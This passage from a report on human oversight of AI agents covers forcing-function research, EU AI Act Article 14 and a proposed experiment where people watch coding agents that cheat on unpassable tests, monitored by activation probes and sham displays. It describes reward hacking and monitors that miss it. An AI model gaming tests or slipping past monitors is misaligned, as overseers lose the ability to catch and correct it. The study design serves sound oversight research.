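The tutors reviewed conversations after they ended, and live supervision may be dull in a different way, with long periods in which nothing happens. Neither MUSE nor the interfaces in the workshops and the tutor study displayed activations, so they provide evidence about warnings, buttons and feedback, but not about whether readings of a model's internals help.

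### Judging before seeing the score

When the engineer opens an alarm, the screen could show the passage and ask for a judgement, such as "cheating", "harmless" or "unclear", before revealing the probe's score. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that pushes people to think a decision through instead of relying on a quick impression.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was wrong a quarter of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing functions required participants to either make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

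When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing function and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad suggestions. Their three designs did not differ significantly, so making people commit to an answer first may be no better than making them wait briefly.

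Overall, people did about equally well with forcing functions (57%) and without them (56%). Since forcing functions helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that they slightly reduced people's accuracy when it was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. An overseer who judges first may similarly reject more bad readings and a few more good ones.

People also rated the forcing functions as significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. Across the experiment, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A developer who chooses the display that overseers prefer could therefore pick the less safe one.

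Having the engineer judge a passage before seeing the probe's output is difficult with alarms, because the alarm itself reveals that the probe has reacted to something. The software could mix unflagged passages into the queue so that an item's arrival doesn't reveal whether the probe flagged it, but each added passage takes time to review. The engineer should also pause a potentially dangerous agent before taking the time to form a careful judgement.

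### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the oversight of high-risk AI systems, which can include systems that grade students. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

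- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

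Nothing in this list requires a display of activations. A pause button is not enough for the last item, since an agent that halts halfway through a payment may not be in a safe state. Awareness of automation bias may also do little by itself. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing functions improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about common errors did.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets its start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The rules will generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their designs later change significantly.

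The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. According to an October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in development. Designers therefore have little official guidance on what counts as effective oversight. Many coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

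### An experiment with planted misbehaviour

Existing trials of live displays did not measure whether people caught misconduct. To measure this, researchers could give coding agents tasks in a sandbox with tests that they can't pass honestly, and record the agents' text, commands and activations. Reviewers who never see the probe's readings would then decide which runs contain misconduct, using evidence such as new tests and changes to files. The researchers should keep the runs in which the probe misses misconduct, so that they don't test the display only on cases where it works.

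The recordings need to come from agents that misbehaved on their own. If researchers wrote the misconduct into the text, the activations might differ from those of a model that cheated by itself. Participants would watch the recordings at their original speed. Using recordings lets everyone judge the same runs, but participants could only stop an agent, not give it new instructions, so the experiment would not test other kinds of correction.

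Each participant, preferably a working programmer, might supervise 20 jobs in a two-hour shift, and one of those jobs would involve misconduct. The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups.

| Group | What participants see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The agents' text and commands | A baseline |
| Text with readings | The same, plus live readings | Testing the display |
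| Text with sham readings | The same display, with readings recorded from unrelated runs | Testing whether the content of the readings matters |
| Automated alarms only | Text and commands, plus an alarm when software detects a high reading, but no readings | Testing whether a person needs to see the readings |

A catch would mean stopping a bad job before it does damage and correctly identifying the problem. The researchers would also count false stops, because an overseer who stopped every job would never miss a bad one. A questionnaire after the shift could measure workload.

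Delay is the time from the first bad step to the stop. If the display helps people catch difficult cases that others miss entirely, those late catches could raise the average delay. The researchers should therefore compare the share of bad jobs that each group has stopped after one minute, two minutes and so on.

Suppose people catch 60% of the bad jobs with text alone and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75%. With one bad job per person, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

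n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.75. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

The experiment therefore needs about 150 people per group, or 600 in total. With 80 per group, about as many as in the 2026 chatbot study, it would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference. If the researchers planned three comparisons between groups, a common correction to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would raise the number to about 200 per group.

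Showing each person several bad jobs would reduce the number of participants needed. If each person saw four, and the correlation between one person's results on different jobs were 0.2, about 60 people per group would be enough. But misconduct would then appear in one job in five, and people find things more easily when they are common. Even a rate of one job in 20 is probably far higher than a real overseer would see.

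The sham group is needed because a display might help for reasons unrelated to the model's internals. A bar labelled "reward hacking" suggests what to look for, and any moving bar might keep a bored person alert. Suppose the groups catch 60% with text alone, 75% with real readings and 74% with sham readings. Comparing only the first two groups would make the readings look useful, although almost all the benefit came from having a display. If the sham group caught only 60%, the researchers could rule out the labels and movement as the explanation for the improvement.

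For the sham display to work as a control, its bars must have the same labels as the real ones and jump roughly as often. The researchers should also tell everyone with a display that it may be wrong. People with real readings should have to outperform both the sham group and the text-only group, because false readings might mislead the sham group and so make a useless display look good by comparison.

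Even if the real readings clearly outperformed the sham readings, that would not prove that the information had to come from activations, because a language model reading the agent's text might produce an equally useful bar. Testing this would require a fifth group and about 150 more people.
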